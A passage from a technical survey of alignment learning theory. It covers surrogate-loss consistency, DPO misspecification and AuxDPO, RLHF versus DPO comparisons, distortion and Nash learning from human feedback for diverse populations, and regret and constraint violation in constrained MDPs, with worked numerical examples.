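where R(f) is the error rate of rule f, R_φ(f) is its average surrogate loss, the starred terms are the lowest values any rule can achieve, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), ψ(t) = t, so a surrogate excess of 0.01 allows at most one extra percentage point of errors. For the logistic loss, ψ(t) is about t²/2, and the same excess allows up to 14 points.

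The starred terms refer to all possible rules, not just those in the class. If the best surrogate loss in the class is 0.1 nats above the lowest possible, the inequality allows an error rate about 44 percentage points above the lowest possible, and more data cannot reduce that figure.

The rule with the lowest surrogate loss may be one of the worst in the class. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show this with points on a line. Suppose 99% of the points lie 0.005 from zero, with positive labels on the right and negative labels on the left. The other 1% lie at a distance of 1 and have the opposite labels. If scores must be linear, the best rule labels everything right of zero as positive and misclassifies 1% of the points. The logistic loss is lowest for a line that slopes the other way and misclassifies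 99%, because each distant point affects the slope far more than each near one. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex surrogate can fail this badly, however small the best linear rule's error rate.

If some linear rule classifies all but a share ν of the points correctly with a margin of at least 1/B, minimising the hinge loss gives an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. With ν = 1% and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 11%. No convex surrogate can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of about two.

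Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, consider rules that must satisfy a requirement such as fairness or simplicity. If the requirement restricts only which groups of inputs a rule may label positive, the hinge loss always leads to the best permitted rule, but the logistic loss may not. If the scores must also have a particular form, such as a straight line, the hinge loss can also lead to a worse rule. The same results apply to policies that assign treatments to people.

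More recent work defines the goal for a given class H, calling a surrogate H-consistent if approaching the lowest surrogate loss in H also means approaching the lowest true loss in H. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives bounds of this kind that also apply before the limit. The bounds include a "minimizability gap", the lowest average loss of any single rule in H minus the lowest average loss possible when a different rule from H can be chosen for each input. In the example with points on a line, a separate line for each point could bring the logistic loss as close to zero as desired, but no single line gets below 0.69 nats. With a gap this large, the bound allows almost any error rate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) applies the theory to preference learning and notes that the older consistency results guarantee nothing for restricted classes such as neural networks.

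### DPO as a projection

DPO treats β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as the reward that policy π implies for response y. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what happens when the class cannot express the true reward in this form. With unlimited comparisons, DPO picks the policy whose implied reward minimises

Σ n(y, y′) × KL(p\*(y, y′) ‖ p(y, y′)).

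Here n(y, y′) is the number of times people compared the two responses, p\* is the true chance that they prefer y, and p is the chance under the implied reward. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the rewards the class can express. If the class can express the true reward, the sum can reach zero whatever the counts are. Otherwise the counts determine which errors matter most.

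In the example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policies in the class have one parameter, θ, and give the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Apart from a shared constant, the implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. Raising the implied reward of response 1 relative to response 3 therefore lowers that of response 2 by the same amount.

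Now suppose people compare only responses 1 and 3. They prefer response 1 in 73% of cases, and DPO matches this by setting θ = 1/β, or 0.1 at β = 10. The probability of response 2, the best one, falls from 33% to 30%, and the true value falls from 1 to 0.968. Setting θ to −0.1 would have raised the true value to 1.035. At β = 1, DPO sets θ to 1, which is further in the wrong direction, and the true value falls to 0.845.

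More data or better optimisation would not help, because the example already assumes an exact minimum and unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Coverage is also good, since the reference policy gives every response equally often. θ would still move the wrong way with less one-sided data, as long as more than about 65% of the comparisons were between responses 1 and 3 and the other two pairs shared the rest equally.

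| Policy, at β = 10 | θ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.000 |
| Highest true reward in the class | towards −∞ | approaches 2 |
| Highest regularized reward in the class | −0.053 | 1.018 |
| Best fit, only responses 1 and 3 compared | 0.100 | 0.968 |
| Best fit, all pairs compared equally often | −0.043 | 1.014 |
| Best fit, only responses 2 and 3 compared | −0.200 | 1.073 |

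Policies in the class can come as close as desired to always giving the best response, so the class is large enough when measured by true reward. But it does not contain the regularized optimum, which DPO assumes is attainable. That policy would have to raise responses 1 and 2 together relative to response 3.

### Two-stage RLHF and AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its learned reward is accurate and its optimisation is exact. It then picks the policy in the class with the highest true value minus KL penalty. The reference policy is in the class and its KL penalty is zero, so the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as the reference policy's.

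Gopalan and colleagues also examine which parts of the reward affect a small RLHF update. Adding δ(y) to the reward of each response leaves the update unchanged if

Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇ ln π(y) = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters at the reference policy. In the three-response example, this holds whenever δ is the same for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards [1, 2, 0] can therefore be split into [−0.5, 0.5, 0], which the class can express, and [1.5, 1.5, 0], which has no effect on the update. The first part corresponds to θ = −0.05 at β = 10, close to the exact regularized best of −0.053.

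Their repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response and allows only offsets that satisfy this equation. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting that part no longer distorts the policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough β, AuxDPO comes as close as desired to the policy with the highest regularized reward in the class. The comparisons must still link all the responses, because if people compared only responses 1 and 3, the offsets could explain their preferences at any θ.

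The version for large models only approximates the condition. The condition has one equation per trainable weight, but each comparison adds only two offsets, so usually the only exact solution sets every offset to zero. The implementation therefore replaces the condition with a penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero, an approximation the theorem does not cover.

In tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test set and training data. IPO, another method that trains directly on preferences, beat AuxDPO in one. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the largest model answered 25.4% correctly before training. After training on general preference data, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training on MMLU-Pro questions, the figures were 46.6%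 and 52.0%. The tests did not include two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to match.

### When the reward class is too small

RLHF's advantage depends on learning the reward accurately, but reward models have limits too. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods by their regularised value under the true reward, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too small |
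|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the regularized optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class is too small | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

One of their examples has the same form as the three-response problem, but has true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and compares all pairs equally often. People like responses 1 and 2 equally, so DPO leaves θ at 0 for every β and still gives the worthless response a third of the time. At β = 0.1, RLHF gives it about once in 22,000 times by concentrating on one of the two good responses. This difference depends on a weak penalty, because above β = 1/3 RLHF also stays at the reference policy.

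Shi and colleagues then restrict the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can be anything, but the reward model must score response 3 halfway between the other two. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged, while DPO reaches the regularized optimum.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but can express the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO produce equally good policies. DPO that collects new comparisons during training can sometimes do better than both. When only the policy class is too small, DPO cannot always match RLHF, even with a specially designed way of collecting comparisons.

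*DDO-RM* (2026) cautions that the strongest separations depend on stylized constructions. Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured RLHF over an online version of DPO, while training only the last block and output layer of the reward model favoured DPO. These results match the theory, but they come from three runs per setting on one small model.

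### Approximation error and estimation error

Let π_Π be the policy in the class with the highest true reward, and π_fit the policy that training would reach with unlimited data. The true shortfall of the learned policy π̂ then has three parts:

V(π†) − V(π̂) = [V(π†) − V(π_Π)] + [V(π_Π) − V(π_fit)] + [V(π_fit) − V(π̂)].

The first part is the approximation error, caused by the limits of the class. The second comes from training on an objective other than true reward. The third is the estimation error, caused by having a finite sample. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, when only responses 1 and 3 are compared and β = 10, the approximation error is zero and the second part is 1.03. The strong penalty causes most of this, since even the unrestricted regularized optimum has a true value of only 1.067. The small class accounts for the remaining 0.10.

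Adding policies to a class can only reduce the approximation error, but it weakens the guarantee on the estimation error. With more candidates, a bad policy is more likely to fit a finite sample well by chance. The χPO bound, for example, contains a factor of roughly √(ln|Π|/n). With a million comparisons and 16-bit weights, this factor is about 0.03 for policies with 100 trainable weights, 0.3 for 10,000 and 3 for a million.

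A policy also has a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model has to choose the first token before the rest exists. In the regularized optimum, the probability of each token depends on the average of exp(r/β) over continuations sampled from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy reaches a correct answer 1% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.25, the optimum raises the odds of the second opening relative to the first by a factor of about 4.1. To match this, the policy has to represent those success rates, which the reward model doesn't need in order to recognise a correct answer.

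Shi and colleagues argue that this makes DPO need more data than a reward model does, even when both classes are large enough. In their two-token problem, the reward depends on k of d features, but DPO's target depends on many more. With n comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is of order (k ln d)/n for a reward model and d/n for DPO. If d = 1,000, k = 10 and n is one million, these are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

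Achieving the smaller error requires searching over sets of features, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000. For a computationally efficient method, the bound is √(k ln d/n), or 0.008 here, which is worse than DPO's. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², and in that range the efficient method's bound is never better. So the theorem does not establish an advantage for practical reward learning. However, in Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards when data were scarce.

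### Are large networks nearly realizable?

One could reply that a network with billions of weights can come close enough to the ideal policy for misspecification not to matter. The three-response class is far from realizable because, for every θ, the implied rewards get the difference between some pair of responses wrong by at least 1.5. If the true rewards were ten times smaller, this minimum error would be 0.15. With only responses 1 and 3 compared and β = 10, DPO would then still move θ in the wrong direction, but the true value would fall by 0.0003 instead of 0.032.

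Near-realizability also limits how badly DPO can fit the data. If some policy in the class gets every reward difference right to within 0.1, the best fit has an average excess log loss of at most 0.00125 nats per comparison. Because this is an average, errors on rare responses can still be large.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that size is enough. A binary verifier accepts or rejects each finished response, and the ideal policy samples from the reference policy but keeps only accepted responses. The paper cites results showing that for some standard language models and simple verifiers, no model that generates one token at a time can match the ideal policy. It adds that the best available policy may then be very different from the ideal one. The cited results prove only that such cases exist, so they do not show how large the mismatch is for ordinary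 requests.

The experiments by Gopalan and colleagues provide more direct but mixed evidence. Accuracy generally rose as they trained a larger share of the weights, but it rose little once that share passed 75%. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter, as expected if misspecification matters most in small classes. But AuxDPO also did better when they trained every weight, even though a nearly realizable network should have benefited little from the offsets. The offsets may help in other ways, such as by absorbing label noise, so AuxDPO's advantage does not isolate the effect of misspecification.

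The number of weights in a network can also overstate the size of the class. A developer who trains only an adapter searches a much smaller set of policies than the full network could express. Reward models are also often smaller than the policies they train. Shi and colleagues cite a system that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy. Even if that policy class was nearly realizable, the reward class may not have been.

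## The best average outcome for many people

Every comparator so far depends on there being one true reward. When people want different things from the same prompt, no single reward describes all their preferences. The usual comparator is then the policy with the highest average utility across the population, where a person's utility for a response is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value it.

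### The representative user

Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards equal to κ times their own utilities, so that κ measures how sharply choices follow utility. Take κ = 5 and two responses that people disagree about:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 88% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.40 | 53% |

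B has the higher average utility, but A wins 53% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons therefore gives A a reward 0.125 higher than B's, which reproduces the data exactly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) attribute such a reward to a "mythical user". This user slightly prefers A, while every real person clearly prefers either A or B. A policy that always gives A has zero regret for the mythical user, but its average utility for real people is 0.24 when 0.40 was available.

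Unlike the reward errors that arise with a single user, this loss occurs even with unlimited data, perfect coverage and unrestricted classes. It occurs, again, because the logistic curve flattens at large differences. The 40% already choose B 99.3% of the time. Even if they valued B infinitely and chose it every time, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

Pooled comparisons can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone values A at 0.425 and B at 0.40. A would win 53% of the time there too, but it would be the better response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such pairs of populations exist whenever the link between utility and choice is nonlinear.

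Asking each person the same question twice could help distinguish the two populations. If the two answers were independent, people would repeat their choice 87% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. Real people may remember their first answer, but Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about its structure. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

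### Borda scores

With more than two responses, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda score, which is a response's chance of beating one drawn at random from those that people compare. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise changing its reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score. This assumes that every response can have its own reward and that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently.

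The Borda rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them. Its results also depend on which responses are in the data. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others. Restricting the reward class can cause worse errors. They describe a theorem showing that a linear reward can rank one response above a second even though every annotator prefers the second.

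Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. In the two-response example, it turns A's 53% into 100%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

### The loss that no method can avoid

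Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the method's policy, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the two-response example, always giving A produces a ratio of 0.40/0.24, or about 1.67.

They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

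(κ/2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ)).

This is about 2.5 at κ = 5. The proof uses one special response hidden among many ordinary ones. For instance, suppose about 2.5% of people value the special response at 1 and the ordinary ones at 0, while the other 97.5% value each ordinary response at 0.01 and the special one at 0. At κ = 5, either response in any comparison is equally likely to be preferred. The special response has an average utility of 0.025, compared with 0.010 for each ordinary response, but a method can find it only by luck.

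The factor of 2.5 is how much more weak preferences count than strong ones, per unit of utility. Near indifference, the chance of a choice shifts at a rate of κ/4, or 1.25, per unit of utility. A preference of strength 1 shifts the chance by 0.49, and 1.25/0.49 is about 2.5.

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss is small, as in this construction, where the loss is only 0.015. The ratio also depends on where utility is zero, which can't be determined from comparisons. If the 60% in the two-response example valued both responses 0.6 higher, their choices and the loss of 0.16 would stay the same, but the ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.27. A bound on distortion therefore doesn't translate directly into a bound on regret, which is a difference in value.

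Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible value for κ. If a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The bound grows with κ because people who choose with perfect consistency reveal nothing about how strongly they feel. Under the older assumption that choices are never random, the unavoidable distortion grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of a response's features, and obtains bounds that depend on the number of features instead.

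### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same KL limit. It does this without fitting a reward. Such a policy always exists because two players who compete by choosing policies have the same options, so neither can have an advantage. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the policy mixes all three. Without a KL limit, the policy is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

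Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF matches their lower bound exactly. One of the policies it must hold its own against is π\*, the policy with the highest average utility within the limit. To turn this win rate into utility, they bound the logistic curve by straight lines. For any person, the chance of preferring x to y is at most

1/2 + (κ/4)·u(x) − (1/(1 + exp(−κ)) − 1/2)·u(y).

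Let x come from the NLHF policy and y from π\*, and average over people. The left side is at least 1/2, so at κ = 5

0 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of NLHF) − 0.493 × (average utility of π\*).

NLHF therefore achieves at least 39% of the best average utility possible within the KL limit. The proof holds for every reference policy, every KL limit and every way of choosing which pairs to compare, as long as each pair is compared at least sometimes.

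This is the best possible worst case, but it doesn't mean NLHF finds the best response. In the two-response example, A wins 53% of comparisons, so without a KL limit NLHF always gives A, as RLHF does.

The table compares the two methods' worst cases when the KL limit has no effect. DPO behaves like RLHF here because the policy class is unrestricted.

| κ | NLHF, and the lower bound for any method | RLHF and DPO |
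|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | between 3.5 and 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | between 8.0 and 25 |

### How a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in κ. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction has three answers:

| Answer | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
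| Passable | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

Suppose nearly all comparisons involve the popular answer. At κ = 5, the niche answer beats the popular one 3.6% of the time and the passable answer beats it 3.2% of the time, so the niche answer gets a higher reward than the passable one. In a direct comparison, 71% of people would prefer the passable answer to the niche one, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

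This would be harmless if RLHF could choose the popular answer, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy splits nearly all its responses between the passable and niche answers, and gives the popular one so rarely that no policy within the KL limit can make it common. RLHF then chooses the niche answer, which has an average utility of 0.03. NLHF uses the direct comparison and chooses the passable answer, which has an average utility of 0.194, about 6.5 times as high.

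When κ is large, the passable answer almost never beats the popular one, so a tiny minority is enough to put the niche answer ahead. This is why the ratio grows exponentially. At κ = 10, if the passable answer is worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of 0.02% is enough, and the ratio is about 500.

RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at a fixed κ, even when the KL limit plays no part, if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses for three groups of equal size. The first response is worth 1/3 to everyone. At κ = 5, the second is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. Its average utility is only 0.325, but it wins 50.9% of comparisons with the first. At each later step, the group with the highest utility drops to 0, and each of the other two gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. If people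 mostly compare neighbours in the chain, every step raises the learned reward while average utility falls towards zero. NLHF avoids this because it uses the win rate of every pair, including rarely compared ones.

Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits the same model to users' choices between chatbots. The leaderboard samples new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its pairs are not independent draws.

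The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with a cap on the size of the learned reward. They find that, for a typical range of KL penalties, distortion grows like κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. If the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is of order κ, which is optimal up to a constant.

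This result is reassuring for ordinary mismatches, because a hundredfold difference in probability has a logarithm of only 4.6. At κ = 5, the proof of the exponential bound requires the reference policy to give the popular answer with a probability below 10⁻¹²⁸, which corresponds to a logarithm of about 300. Developers can also avoid much of the problem by collecting comparisons from the reference policy itself, although the loss from having only one comparison per person would remain.

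### Benchmarks that move with the learner

Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best average utility achievable within the same KL limit. In the three-answer example, this benchmark is the passable answer, so NLHF has a ratio of 1 even though the popular answer's average utility is 0.78 higher. Distortion doesn't measure this difference, which is called the comparator gap.

In a footnote to their paper, they consider using as the benchmark the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than the learned policy is. They reject this because a method that always returned the reference policy would have a KL divergence of zero. The reference policy would then be the only policy it was compared against, so the method would count as perfect without having done anything.

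Suppose the reference policy gives a worthless response 98% of the time, a decent one worth 0.5 to everyone 1% of the time and an excellent one worth 1 to everyone 1% of the time. Keeping this policy unchanged gives an average utility of 0.015. Always giving the decent response raises the average to 0.5, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy, but a policy with the same divergence could always give the excellent response. With the moving benchmark, the always-decent policy has a ratio of 2 and the unchanged policy has a ratio of 1, although the always-decent policy's average utility is 33 times as high. If the benchmark for both were the best policy within a fixed limit of 4.6 nats, the unchanged policy's ratio would be 67.

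The same issue affects the guarantee for NLHF in practice. Developers usually set a penalty weight rather than a KL limit, so training determines how far the policy ends up from the reference. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues derive for this version compares the policy only with others that are no further from the reference. With a heavy enough penalty, the policy barely changes and the guarantee still holds.

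A moving benchmark can show how well a method used the distance it moved, but not whether the method moved far enough. More generally, if a learner's choices can lower its benchmark, a small gap between the two may mean either that the learner is good or that the benchmark is poor. Comparators that restart from the learner's current state have the same weakness. One remedy is to fix the comparator before training, and another is to report its value alongside the gap.

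### Serving different groups differently

The best single policy for everyone may itself be a poor benchmark. In the two-response example, that policy has an average utility of 0.40. A system that knew each user's group could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, for an average of 0.64.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop an algorithm for such cases that learns one policy that can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. With enough data, it achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite response within the KL limit, the group's distortion approaches 1. Grouping does not improve the worst case if membership carries no information about preferences.

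One test of the algorithm used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. It covered six overlapping groups, including the whole population. Another test used synthetic ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The table gives the average distortion of the worst-served group when choices follow the ratings exactly.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
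|---|---|---|
| Group-aware algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained uniform policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, NLHF raised average utility for the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so its worst-served group did worse than under random choice.

These figures are much better than the theory guarantees. The theoretical bound is infinite when choices are perfectly consistent, and at κ = 4 it is 2.07 even with unlimited data. NLHF's worst-group distortion in the coffee study was 1.27. The finite-sample guarantee is also weak with about 3,000 comparisons. At 95% confidence, it rules out only that another policy beats the group-aware one by a margin of more than 0.85 across the whole population, where 1 would mean winning every comparison. The experiment therefore supports the method much more than the theorem does. However,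 Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample, so other groups might benefit less.

### Average utility as a goal

Average utility is a contested goal. In the two-response example, always giving B maximises it but gives 60% of people nothing. Giving A 71% of the time provides both groups with an expected utility of 0.286. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would prefer this policy, even though always giving B yields an average 1.4 times as high. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, which also favours broad approval. They note that one comparison per person is not enough to optimise such goals, because a population evenly split between strong opposing preferences can produce the same data as an indifferent one.

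Averaging also assumes that one person's utility is comparable with another's. Gölz and colleagues put everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1 and give everyone the same κ, but choices depend only on the product of κ and the difference in utility. Suppose the 40% who prefer B value it at 0.4 instead of 1 and have a κ of 12.5 instead of 5. They make the same choices, but B's average utility falls to 0.16 and A becomes the better response. Even unlimited comparisons from each person could not distinguish a strong preference from a high κ.

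Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a diverse population. The preference for the 71% policy suggests that even the claim that it is necessary can be disputed. The average also leaves out non-users who are affected by a response. If the 40% like B because it helps them deceive other people, the average counts their benefit but not the harm to the people they deceive.

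## The best policy within a constraint

A designer can account for harm that an average leaves out by scoring it separately and limiting it. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within set limits. Over an episode of H steps, a policy π has expected total reward V(π) and expected total cost C(π), and b is the limit on that cost. The comparator is the policy with the highest V(π) among those with C(π) ≤ b. Theorems about this comparator usually assume that the learner observes samples of the true cost, although in practice the cost may itself be learned.

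Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes in each episode. The fast route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2, and the slow route has a reward and cost of 0. If the limit on expected cost is 1, the comparator takes the fast route half the time and has a value of 0.5. Without the limit, the best policy would always take the fast route and earn 1, so the comparator earns only half the available reward by design.

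Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy within a constraint may have to be random, as it is here. In that case, the usual method of working backwards from the last step and picking the best action each time fails. A linear program can find the comparator instead. Its variables are the probabilities of reaching each situation and taking each action there, and expected reward and expected cost are linear in them.

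### The Lagrangian and the Slater condition

Linear programs become slow in large problems, so most practical methods put a price on the cost. They use the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ[C(π) − b],

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price per unit of cost above the limit. One player chooses the policy to maximise L, and the other chooses the price to minimise it. In a constrained MDP, the value of this game equals the comparator's value.

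The theorems also need the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost at least ξ below the limit b, for some ξ > 0. This margin ξ is called the Slater gap. The condition bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ\*. At λ\*, no policy's expected reward plus λ\* times (b − its expected cost) exceeds the comparator's value V\*. For the Slater policy, this sum is at least its expected reward plus λ\*ξ, so if rewards are non-negative, λ\* is at most V\*/ξ.

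For the robot, the slow route has ξ = 1, so the best price is at most 0.5, and it is exactly 0.5. At that price, the fast route's cost cancels its reward, and the two routes are equally good.

### Weak and strong violation

A learner that starts without knowing the environment uses a different policy π_t in each episode t. There are two ways to add up its violations over T episodes:

- weak violation is the sum of C(π_t) − b, so a cautious episode offsets an excessive one;
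- strong violation is the sum of max{0, C(π_t) − b}, which counts only the excesses.

If the robot alternates between the two routes for 1,000 episodes, its costs alternate between 0 and 2, so its weak violation is 0 but its strong violation is 500. Measuring its reward against the comparator's 0.5 likewise gives a weak regret of 0 and a strong regret of 250.

Reward regret can also be negative, as Efroni and colleagues note, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the comparator. Over 1,000 episodes, a robot that always takes the fast route has a weak reward regret of −500 and a strong reward regret of 0. Only its violation of 1,000 shows that it breaks the limit. A bound on reward regret therefore means little without a bound on violation.

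Efroni and colleagues analysed four learning algorithms. The two based on linear programs had strong regret and strong violation that grew like the square root of the number of episodes. They could bound only weak regret and weak violation for the two based on the Lagrangian. They believed this difference came from the optimisation method rather than a loose proof, and left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better. The question matters in practice because one of their linear programs has on the order of S²AH variables, or a billion for 1,000 situations (S), 10 actions (A) and 100 steps (H).

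### Why the learner oscillates

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight when the constrained quantity exceeds its limit and lowers the weight when there is slack. Suppose the robot always picks the better route at the current weight, and the weight changes by 0.2 times the excess or slack. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the robot switches to the slow route, the weight falls to 0.4, and the robot switches back, alternating forever after that. A smaller step would keep the weight closer to 0.5, but the robot would still switch between routes.

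Primal-dual methods gradually update the policy as well as the Lagrange multiplier. This smooths the jumps, but each update still depends on the other variable's latest value, so the policy and multiplier circle the solution and only their averages converge.

The standard guarantee therefore covers a mixture policy, which picks one of the past policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the mixture meets the constraint only on average over that random choice, and that any single policy in it may violate the constraint badly. A developer who drew one of the robot's past policies and kept it would have about a 50% chance of deploying a robot that always takes the fast route. Drawing a new policy for each episode would meet the constraint on average, but the developer would have to store every past policy.

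### Lagrangian methods without cancellation

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) partly answers the open question. Its algorithm uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for excess cost. With a step size of 1, the robot would take the fast route 75% of the time in the first episode. The price would then go straight to 0.5, and the robot would take each route half the time from the second episode on.

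This algorithm achieves square-root bounds on strong regret and strong violation. However, it requires a policy known to be strictly safe, along with that policy's safety margin, and uses the policy for an initial period. Computing each later update is also harder than solving an ordinary planning problem.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) proved the first sublinear strong bounds for a primal-dual method. The method adds two terms to the Lagrangian: τ times the policy's entropy, which rewards randomness, and τλ²/2, which discourages large values of the multiplier λ. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, the entropy term makes the best policy for each λ unique, and that policy now changes smoothly with λ. Together, the two terms damp the oscillation enough for the current policy to converge.

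But the policy converges to a slightly wrong point. With τ = 0.1, the robot settles at a price of 0.495 and takes the fast route 52.5% of the time, which gives an expected cost of 1.05. It no longer oscillates, but its expected cost exceeds the limit by 0.05 in every episode. The excess equals τ times the price, so a smaller τ reduces it but also weakens the damping.

To relate this solution back to the original problem, Müller and colleagues (2024) bound the violation of the current policy by

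H^(3/2) √(2Φ) + τΛ + (H²/ξ + τH ln A)/Λ,

where Φ measures how far the current policy and price are from the regularized solution, Λ is a cap on each price and A is the number of actions. The reward shortfall is at most the first term plus τH ln A. A high cap makes the last term of the violation bound small but increases the middle one. For K episodes, they set τ to K^(−1/7) and make Λ proportional to K^(1/14), so both terms shrink like K^(−1/14). In an unknown environment, the error from estimating it contributes a term of the same order. Summed over K episodes, this gives strong regret and strong violation of order K^(13/14), which they round to K^0.93.

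This rate is very slow. Ignoring constants, the average violation per episode over a million episodes is 0.37, compared with 0.001 at the square-root rate. Halving the 0.37 takes about 16,000 times as many episodes.

The simulations by Müller and colleagues are more encouraging. They used small random problems with five situations, five actions and five steps, designed so that the reward conflicted with the constraint. The unregularized method kept breaking the limit, and changing its step size changed how fast it oscillated but not how far. The regularized method settled down. The unregularized method looked better on the weak measures, and its reward regret could be negative because its policies were unsafe on average. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment because the theoretical ones would need many episodes to show any benefit, so the simulations support the damping but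 do not test the rate.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reached the square-root rate without regularization in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm sets the Lagrange multiplier to a fixed high value if the last policy appeared to break the limit, and to zero otherwise. The high value is (H + 1)/ξ, where ξ is the largest Slater gap that any policy achieves. For the robot this is 2, which exceeds the 0.5 of extra reward earned by each unit of cost above the limit.

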